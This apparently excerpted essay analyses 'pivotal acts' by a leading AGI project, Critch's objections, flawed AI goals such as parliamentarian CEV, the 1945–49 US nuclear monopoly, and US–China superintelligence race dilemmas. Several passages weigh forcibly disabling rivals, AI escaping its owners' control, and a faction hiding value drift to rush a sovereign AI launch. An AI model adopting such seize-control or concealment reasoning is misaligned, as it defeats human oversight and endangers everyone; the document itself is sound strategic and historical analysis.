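An attempt may also stop some projects and miss others. Companies that publish their work and use well-known data centres are easier to find than secret military projects, so an incomplete act might remove the more careful competitors. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 10% chance per year of launching a system that destroys the world. The table shows the chance that none of them does.

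| Rivals left after the act | No disaster in 5 years | No disaster in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 7% | 0.5% |
| Two | 35% | 12% |
| One | 59% | 35% |
| One, which doubles its yearly risk out of fear | 33% | 11% |

Stopping four of the five greatly improves the odds, but the danger is still enormous. If the attack frightens the survivor into taking twice the risk, half of the five-year benefit disappears, and the world is slightly worse off than if two calm rivals had survived.

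Governments would also rebuild their chip factories, probably in secret and under guard, and would treat whoever had destroyed the old ones as an enemy. Better algorithms would help them catch up. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project that once needed all the world's chips would need only 1% of them within seven years. An act like this is a partial exit, which helps if people use those years to reach an agreement or solve the safety problem, but leaves the world worse off if they spend them preparing for the next attack.

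Finally, the act may work completely. Every rival project stops, the AI does what its owners tell it to, and nobody else has anything like it. The owners cannot stop using it, because somebody could start another project later. Stopping rivals for good means monitoring the world's computers indefinitely and being ready to use force. The single act turns into an unelected government, possibly run by a small group that no one can remove, which could be a bad lock-in.

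MIRI researchers say that whoever performs the act should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that lets humanity's morals keep developing. They argue that nobody should lock in their own values, just as nobody today would want the Romans to have locked in theirs. In their view, if the group does this properly, it should hardly matter which group performs the act. They also expect that people able to make AGI safe will tend to understand the hazard of lock-in and want to avoid it. This seems to me a weak safeguard, because skill at controlling AI is poor evidence of a willingness to give up power. The person giving the orders may also be a chief executive or a general rather than a safety researcher, and colleagues who agreed on the act could disagree about what should come after it.

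### Harm from the intention alone

Preparing for a pivotal act would take years, and the preparation can do harm even if the act never happens. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which he wrote after meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AGI company should forcibly shut down all the others. He was relieved that the leading companies did not seem to agree.

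Critch expects a company planning a pivotal act to have trouble from the start. It would have to hire people who are comfortable with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the staff grew, they would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If the company gained a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Employees who changed jobs would tell competitors about the plan. People at other companies would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks to build a powerful system first.

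The earlier condition for a worthwhile attempt can include this cost. Let *c* be the harm done by the intention, and *a* the chance that the project ever has an AI strong enough to try. The plan is worth adopting only if

*a* × [*p*(*G* − *W*) − (1 − *p*)*k*] > *c*

With illustrative values of 0.5 for *W*, 0.8 for *G*, 0.1 for *k* and an even chance of success, the part in square brackets is 0.1. A company with a one-in-ten chance of getting that far should adopt the plan only if the intention harms the world by less than 0.01. If five companies adopt the same plan, the world may suffer that harm five times, though at most one of them can be first.

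Critch also rejects the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world allows every project to continue, one will probably build an unsafe system. But he does not think it follows that the first company to succeed must stop the others itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to have some way of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AGI companies being the ones that plan to build it.

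Several people replied that this assumes too much about governments. One commenter said that supporters of pivotal acts were not committing a fallacy, only being more pessimistic about whether evidence would persuade global institutions to act. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without arguing that getting all the major governments to act together would be easier. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions leading up to it, and that those intentions would cause fear and panic in other labs long before anyone was ready to act.

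A decision-maker needs Wentworth's comparison. Critch's answer does not provide it, but does show that the comparison has to begin years before the act. The two options also affect each other, since governments may find it harder to cooperate if they suspect that a company in one of their countries is preparing to disarm the rest.

Another commenter doubted the premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share, arguing that if the first AGI were safe, it might protect people without shutting anyone down, by developing vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals reach compromises. The commenter later conceded a large gap in this argument, since safety work takes time and money, and a careful project that started in the lead might fall behind less cautious ones.

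### A shared process instead of a single act

Two months after the first essay, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He accepts that humanity needs a large change of direction, but wants many institutions to bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet combined with a network of devices that could disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed different parts of it.

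Critch thinks a process is safer than a pivotal act because it can happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is more practical, because it does not alarm everyone else or require staff willing to break the law for the greater good. He admits that it poses very difficult coordination problems, and does not claim that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other readers argued that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complex and easy to update, so a superhuman attacker could probably break into it. They added that a false alarm could lead to an attack on an innocent facility, possibly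 in another country. These objections show that sharing the work among many institutions leaves open what happens to those that refuse to take part, but they do not favour the single act, which would need the same monitoring afterwards.

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI argued that a careful project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make a disaster more likely overall. He compared this to American regulators restricting COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to be ashamed of discussing pivotal acts, in case one turned out to be necessary. A participant who leaned towards Critch's side gave acts planned in this way only a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution.

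Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of *W*. A pessimist who puts *W* at 0.05 can lose at most 0.05 from a failure that ends in nothing worse than extinction. If success would be worth 0.3, the attempt makes sense with at least a 17% chance of success. Someone who puts *W* at 0.5, values success at 0.6 and expects to lose 0.3 from a failure should want at least a 75% chance.

Pessimism about alignment also makes it seem less likely that the AI will obey, and this has led some supporters to change their minds. One who used to favour the uploading route no longer thinks that pivotal acts using AI are the best path. He doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time to use an aligned AI against extinction, so he now prefers international agreements to ban dangerous technology, along with research to make people better able to handle it. He also sees a problem with keeping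 the pivotal act as a last resort, because by the time everyone is sure that agreements have failed, it may be too late to prepare one.

### Pressure from inside the winning group

Even if a pivotal act succeeds and no outside rival can threaten the winners again, they might still have very little time. A 2024 argument about internal time pressure makes this point with a scenario deliberately generous to the people involved.

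A group of people repeatedly enhances its own intelligence. As a precaution, only a quarter of the members receive each new version of the enhancement. They then build a limited AI that does a specific protective job and does not try to reorganise the world. It uploads them, gives them unlimited time to think, removes every threat from competing projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. It also guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal they give it.

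The members can launch a sovereign AI, which acts on its goal worldwide without waiting for instructions, by majority vote. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case the enhancement has harmful side effects. The group already has a popular proposal for the sovereign's goal. Nobody has found a serious problem with the proposal, and the group plans to examine it for a long time before acting.

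After some reflection, the newest generation realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. Its members now care deeply about something that matters to nobody else. If the others find out, they can take away its votes, and it will permanently lose its say over the details of the sovereign, such as how the AI works out what people would want, how it settles disagreements and who can switch it off. The newest generation could confess and hope to keep its votes, or press for a launch before anyone notices.

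The group might well get its way. Its members are the most capable minds in existence, and an enhancement that made them better at explaining important new ideas has probably made them more persuasive in general. They can also truthfully tell the others that waiting is dangerous, because the next generation's values might drift too, and that generation might hide the change.

This choice can look reasonable in a simple expected-value calculation. Suppose that launching with a sound goal is worth 1, launching with a flawed goal is worth −3, and *d* is the chance of a flaw. The expected value of launching is then 1 − 4*d*. If the newest generation values a future under the others' control at 0.6, launching is better for it whenever *d* is below 10%. For the others, who could spend centuries checking the goal, waiting might be worth 0.95, so launching is better for them only if *d* is below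 1.25%. Like the frightened government in Binder's model, the newest generation accepts a larger risk because it risks a loss from delay that the others do not face.

The group may still choose a bad goal, however intelligent its members are. Building an AI that reliably pursues a given goal takes a different skill from foreseeing what would happen if it succeeded, just as engineers who can put a person on the Moon may not be good at predicting how the programme will affect society. Selecting people for engineering skill might even select against foresight. A few enhanced people working in a hurry might also miss a flaw that the best critic among billions of ordinary people would have found.

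The same pressure can arise without enhancement or secrets. Suppose a limited AI lets the whole population launch a sovereign if two-thirds vote for it. One side has 70% support for its goal but loses a percentage point each year as the population changes. It will fall below two-thirds in about three years, so it has good reason to launch before then, even though no rival project exists. A supporter of the act might object that an act that buys so little time was never pivotal, but Yudkowsky's uploading example counts as pivotal because it greatly improves the odds, with no guarantee that the researchers will use their extra time well.

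### A goal that rewards cruelty

The untested goal might be one that experts have known for years. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. People would still disagree, so in a later version, parliamentarian CEV, their delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. This version turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and the more harm they want to do, the more influence they get.

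A simplified form of the bargaining shows how this can happen. Suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery picks one person and the AI carries out that person's wishes. Out of a thousand people, 999 would choose a pleasant world, worth 0.9 to everyone else. The remaining one would choose to torture everyone else, which is worth −1,000 to each victim. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth

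0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 1,000

or about −0.1. Ordinary delegates would therefore accept almost any deal that avoids it, including one in which their lives are barely worth living. If the thousandth person had harmless wishes, they could hold out for about 0.9. If that person wanted ten times as much suffering, the lottery would be worth about −9, and the others would concede even more. An AI that carried out the resulting bargain faithfully could produce a future much worse than extinction.

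Parliamentarian CEV was a prominent proposal, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky added a note about it to his account of CEV in 2023. The case shows that a flaw this serious can survive in a proposal that capable people have read and discussed, though we can't infer from one case how many other proposals have hidden flaws. Nobody was about to build parliamentarian CEV, however, and a goal close to launch would get far more scrutiny if the people in charge allowed time for it.

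In a companion scenario, an AI measures everyone's preferences, rescales them so that each person's vary by the same amount, and maximises the total. Because of an unnoticed side effect of the rescaling, the AI builds a successor that tries to reduce both suffering and the size of the population. People have long and happy lives, but the successor gently persuades them not to go on living for too many centuries, and humanity dies out after a few dozen generations without anyone objecting. The designers had given a "last judge", an idealised version of a person, the power to veto the launch, but the idealisation happened to produce someone too anxious to object to an outcome in which nobody seemed to suffer.

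### How far one scenario can support a general claim

The scenario with the enhanced group is meant to show that research on the goals themselves should start now, because there may be no time for it later. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely. Suppose it depends on six conditions after the successful act: the newest generation's values drift, it hides the change, it would rather launch than confess, it persuades a majority, the goal has a serious flaw, and earlier research would have found that flaw. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the scenario has about a 1.6% chance. At 70% each, the chance is about 12%.

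One possible story refutes the claim that nothing of this kind could happen, but comparing this danger with others requires some estimate of its probability. The argument's requirement that anyone who considers the present state of research safe must describe and block every such path is too strict, because nobody meets that standard for any risk. They need only good reason to think that the combined probability of all the paths is low, though nobody has carefully estimated that either.

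The general claim requires only that some faction can launch, expects to lose that ability, and cares more about keeping control than about the added risk. The shrinking majority meets all these conditions through ordinary politics, so it supports the claim better than the elaborate story does, though it is less vivid.

The scenario also depends on a particular set of rules. The limited AI already enforces votes, so it could enforce a thousand-year waiting period before any launch, which would leave the newest generation nothing to gain by hurrying. It could also require every generation to agree. The other members introduced each enhancement cautiously because they feared side effects, so they ought to be suspicious when the newest generation wants to hurry. But somebody has to think of these rules before the limited AI is running, when its designers would probably be racing outside rivals.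 If a majority could later repeal the waiting period, the newest generation would just push for repeal first.

Finding flaws in goals in advance helps under any of these rules. If a drifted faction knew that its preferred goal would give power to the cruellest people alive, it would probably confess rather than launch. Researchers can help in this way without finding a good goal, because a faction in a hurry is less likely to choose a goal they have ruled out.

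## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

No company or government has carried out a pivotal act, so arguments about what would follow one rest mostly on thought experiments. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from August 1945 to August 1949. American leaders knew that their lead would be temporary. They tried and failed to turn it into permanent international control, and they did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The monopoly was therefore a partial exit. Many of the once-secret papers are now public, so historians can compare what officials believed with what was true.

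### The size of the advantage

Few people knew how many bombs the United States had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put American nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials could say whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred. The U.S. Department of Energy (1993) published official totals more than forty years later. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but both series show a tiny arsenal that grew quickly at the end of the monopoly.

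| Year | Official total | Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

In the spring of 1949 a committee of senior officers under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon estimated what these bombs could do. The war plan of the time, code-named Trojan, assumed that Soviet aggression had forced the United States into war, and called for bombers to attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target and left the chances of delivery to a separate study.

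Even on that generous assumption, they expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40%, and only temporarily. It might kill 2.7 million people, but it would not make the Soviet government surrender. Most Soviet citizens would resent the United States more and become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow it later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted these conclusions, but described the ones about morale as informed opinions on a controversial matter.

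The United States had a nuclear monopoly but not a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. To gain one, it would have needed many more bombs, reliable ways to deliver them, and an army large enough to follow up the strikes. By 1949 the arsenal was growing fast, but the monopoly was about to end.

### How long officials expected it to last

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, estimated three to four, and Conant called Groves's figure "highly unsafe". A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress describes this disagreement and suggests that such a wide range of estimates makes diplomats less likely to treat a problem as urgent.

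Intelligence analysts then made the forecasts worse. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the CIA office responsible expected in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, implying that the monopoly would probably last nearly four more years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, the analysts gave the same date again three days before President Truman announced the test.

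The analysts had put too much trust in one bottleneck, the supply of uranium needed for a bomb. The Soviet Union had little high-grade ore, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. American geologists didn't know about the usable deposits in the Urals. From 1946 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported on its output of very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. This was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts rejected that conclusion because it didn't fit their estimate of Soviet ore. They also based their timetable on the American project, though Soviet scientists had help from stolen information and captured German experts, and already knew that a bomb would work.

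This error does the most damage in a partial exit. A government that expects four more years of safety can reasonably put off a hard negotiation or let an opponent reject a first offer, but if it has only five days left, it has already missed its chance.

### The Baruch Plan

The main American attempt to turn the lead into a lasting arrangement began in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal proposed an international body to run every dangerous stage of atomic energy. The plan relied on early warning. The consultants thought a country that seized one of the body's plants would need about a year to make a significant number of bombs, which would give other countries time to respond.

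Truman's representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, thought a warning was not enough. On 14 June 1946 he presented a revised plan (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and do its own research on explosives so that it could recognise cheating. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to protect itself. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority what it knew about making them.

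The Soviet Union objected to this order and wanted atomic weapons banned, and existing ones destroyed, before international control began. Either order would have left one side exposed. Bush had warned that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so giving up the bomb at once would leave the Soviet side stronger. Under the American order, one of the Authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium, with inspectors free to travel inside the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would have had to reveal how weak their country was after the war while the United States kept its bombs. Truman refused to move first, and told Baruch privately that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

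Baruch's insistence that no country be able to veto punishment made agreement harder still. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding sanctions. The veto existed partly because the United States had refused to let others send American forces to war without its consent when the UN Charter was drafted. Abolishing the veto for atomic matters would have achieved little, since punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule. But the demand gave the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, a strong argument that the plan violated the Charter.

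TIME's *The Inflexibles* named Britain, Canada and the Netherlands among the American allies that also disliked Baruch's inflexibility. It reported that at one stage in December only Australia and Brazil still backed his demand for an immediate decision. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that followed most of his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) summarised Gromyko's objections that the system was not clearly part of the Security Council, that the proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban should come first. Despite the vote, the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Council. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the monopoly was over.

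It is unclear whether a better offer could have succeeded. The congressional study suggests that Baruch may have missed a chance to bargain because he was so certain about the veto. Soviet policy was not completely fixed. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after one of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. But the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had reasons to make his failed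 negotiation look hopeless, but the early start of the Soviet programme supports his view.

If he was right, the plan's details affected who got the blame more than they affected the result. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw a related lesson from these years in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Governments may broadly support radical plans to control an extremely dangerous technology, but that support can be tenuous and cynical. A country can endorse a plan because it expects another country to reject it.

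### The arguments for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The best-known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. His argument depended on what he thought would happen otherwise. In an Amsterdam lecture in October 1947, reported by NZPA, he described a war fought after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs. Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the Continent, American bombers would attack the occupied area, and Soviet bombers would attack Britain.

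Whether this counts as preventive war is disputed. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, says that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to avoid war, and that he later misdescribed his own position. The Spectator (1996) describes the best-known example, a 1959 BBC interview in which Russell was asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia and replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it.

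Whether a threat like Russell's is worth making depends partly on what happens if the other side refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that successful control is worth 0.9, a war 0.4, and the future without a threat 0.6. The threat is worthwhile if the Soviet Union is at least 40% likely to give in. Someone who fears that waiting will lead to a nuclear war, and so values the future without a threat at only 0.45, would need just a 10% chance. Russell was both hopeful about Soviet agreement and gloomy about waiting, so the threat looked attractive to him. Gromyko's judgment of Stalin implies a much lower chance of Soviet agreement. Backing down after a refusal would avoid the war but make later threats less credible.

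Washington never adopted preventive war. One reason was that an attack, as the Harmon committee found, would have killed millions without removing the Soviet government or protecting Western Europe. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 also saw less need to act in 1948 or 1949. Steury notes that CIA analysts consistently judged the Soviet Union unlikely to attack the West, which helped restrain American responses to its provocations. NSC 68, a strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, rejected an unprovoked attack as morally unacceptable to most Americans. It also repeated that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government give in. Since the paper dates from after the first Soviet test, it is better evidence of how officials thought about preventive war in general than of why they held back in 1947.

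If Washington held back because it had too few bombs, a country with a larger lead might not show the same restraint. If it held back on principle, restraint might survive a larger lead, at least in a country whose leaders have to answer to voters.

### What came after the monopoly

Both countries then built far more powerful weapons. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The American lead with the atomic bomb had been four years. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains it.

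The most dangerous moment was probably the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Writers often repeat President Kennedy's reported estimate of "1 in 3 to even" as the chance of nuclear war. The estimate comes from his adviser Theodore Sorensen, who wrote in a 1965 biography that Kennedy had later given these odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war". It is a remembered remark with no calculation behind it, and the wording does not make clear that the war would have been nuclear. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later judged that the risk had been small because both leaders were careful and in control, though still much too large for comfort. But historians have since learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that American officials did not know about, so Kennedy may have missed some of the danger.

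The uncertainty matters a great deal when valuing a partial exit. If a country went through four crises, each as dangerous as Kennedy's lower figure implies, its chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 20%. That chance would be about 6% if the risk of war in each crisis were even, and 96% if it were one in a hundred. The peaceful outcome of 1962 does not show which figure is right, because one such outcome would be unsurprising under any of them.

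### What carries over to AI

Atomic bombs did not help their owners stay ahead, because they could not design better bombs, find a hidden reactor or monitor a defeated enemy. A superintelligence might do all three, which is the main reason to expect a lead in AI to last longer and matter more than the American nuclear lead did. Such a system might turn a partial exit into a secure state, or into a bad lock-in if the people in charge had bad aims.

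AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) uses the nuclear monopoly as a warning against a race. But it also stresses that nuclear weapons need human operators, while a superintelligence would act autonomously and could escape its owner's control.

Reluctance to use an advantage may also be weaker with AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the American monopoly and suggests why human leaders might not press a lead, including fear of the costs, uncertainty about the result and trouble getting their own organisations to cooperate. An AI pursuing its own goals might have few of these inhibitions. If people remain in charge, though, they could have the same doubts. For example, a government with a system that could disable a rival's army might not trust it enough to use it.

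Theft might shorten a lead in AI. Soviet spies could steal designs, but their government still had to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A trained AI system is a file, so a thief with enough chips to run it can steal the finished product. Secrecy can also create distrust. The Soviet government suspected that Washington meant to keep its monopoly, and American caution about sharing information strengthened that suspicion. Rivals of a secret AI project would have similar trouble telling whether its owners planned to protect or dominate them.

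The lesson of the intelligence failure is harder to apply to AI. AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligence project would be difficult to hide, because analysts could track its electricity use, its data centres and the movements of its researchers. This may be true, and analysts with satellites can see far more than anyone could in 1948. But American analysts were just as confident about uranium, which also seemed scarce and easy to measure. Governments that restrict chip exports today could make the same mistake if they treat a rival's chip supply as proof of its progress, since the rival could close the gap undetected with smuggled chips or better algorithms.

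Writers draw different policy lessons from the period. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty, and wants agreements designed to make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial measures aimed at particular dangers, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957. The Agency helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons but left existing arsenals in place. Such partial measures would be much less useful against a technology where a single uncontrolled system could be fatal.

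The nuclear comparison may also make control of AI look easier than it is. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that everyone had seen atomic bombs destroy cities before the negotiations began, while future technologies may cause no such visible harm in advance. Governments could not agree in 1946 even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Negotiators over AI might have to ask for equally large sacrifices based on forecasts and laboratory tests.

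## A race between states for superintelligence

The American nuclear monopoly ended because a rival caught up. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence expect the next lead to last, and they think a democracy should hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out this view at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claimed that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Later that year a commission that reports to the U.S. Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

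Supporters of a race believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon. If China did so first, its government could dominate every other country, and nobody could undo the result. An American lead would prevent that. It would also leave time to slow down before the most dangerous steps, because a country two years ahead can spend most of that time on safety work and still finish first. The winner could then set the terms for everybody else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

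Binder's model gives a rough idea of how much a lead can reduce risk. If a launch would carry a 20% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two extra years bring it down to about 16%. That is a large gain when everyone's life is at stake, but it assumes that the race itself did not add to the risk. If both sides skipped tests to go faster and arrived with a risk of 25%, two years of work would only bring it back to about 20%.

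President Trump still leans towards racing. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Why the reasons to race are also reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the race and work out what else follows from them. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. If either is false, the case for a race fails, because there is no decisive advantage to win or no other state is competing for it.

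The advantage is decisive only if the system brings a very sudden leap in military power, because gradual progress would give other countries time to build their own systems or interfere. The system also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A government that expects to lose that ability must treat a rival's project as a threat to its existence and act before the rival succeeds, since it will be unable to act afterwards.

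Such a government could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles rather than start a nuclear war, and hope that the other side would not risk its own cities in reply. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

Secrecy doesn't remove the danger. Foreign spies who get into the project can steal the trained system and keep pace. If spies can't get in, force may be the only way left to stop the project. Strict security would also concentrate the work in fewer places, which makes a single attack more effective.

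Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. It might try to hide the project, but something this large would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but that would require a race too close to leave any lead for safety. A state with a long enough lead to spend some of it on safety would therefore also give its rivals a reason to attack.

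A state that avoids war still has to control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that the assumptions behind the race make it more likely. A sudden leap in ability leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. The consequences would also be worse, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat the army of the state that owns it.

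Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country that it gives that country over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy, which the American project would be meant to defend, could survive this.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

A supporter of the race can accept all these dangers and still say that it is unavoidable because it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

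The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and the prisoner's dilemma changes only one of them, for illustration.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| This state races and the rival holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

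The disagreement is only about the value of winning alone. Racing is always better if that value is 12, but if it is 2, a state should race only when it expects its rival to race. In the second case, if the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

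The required confidence rises quickly as winning becomes more attractive. If winning alone is worth 8, *p* must be above one in three, and if it is worth 9, above one in two. At 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough. Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples is much less encouraging than their table. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it counts as equally bad, so it builds. It would have to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint to hold back, because the example counts a controlled American superintelligence as a complete success, with no war and no damage at home.

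Rulers may also rank the outcomes differently from their citizens. Most citizens would see a ruler with unlimited power as one of the dangers of winning, but the ruler may see that power as the main attraction. An authoritarian government also has no liberal democracy to lose. If a ruler values winning alone at 12 while the population would value it at 2, the country behaves as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival has to plan for that even if its own leaders would prefer restraint. War and loss of control threaten rulers as well, so this objection doesn't defeat the argument if rulers take those dangers seriously, but they may not. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry when American officials raised it at talks in Switzerland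 in 2024.

Trust also depends on what inspectors can see. Arms treaties often fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with superintelligence, since it would need the largest data centres, which states could keep separate from their military computers. They concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to manage with much less computing power, and that inspectors would struggle to tell military from civilian uses of ordinary AI. If companies approach superintelligence by steadily improving the systems they already sell, it may be hard for inspectors to tell where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins.

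### Deploying at an expected loss

Katzke and Futerman's two states are choosing whether to start. The finance researcher David Tan looks at a race that is already under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy an AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and worth *V*, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, so the first to deploy expects

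π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

while the other expects

−(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe hurts both states equally, so *D* cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off.

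With illustrative values of 10 for *I*, 500 for *D* and 80% for π, leading is better than following once *V* is above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 137.5. If *V* is 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 100, so both want to lead. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until *V* reached 262.5. A larger catastrophe (a higher *D*) raises the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile but not the point at which the rush begins, so the suicide region between them grows.

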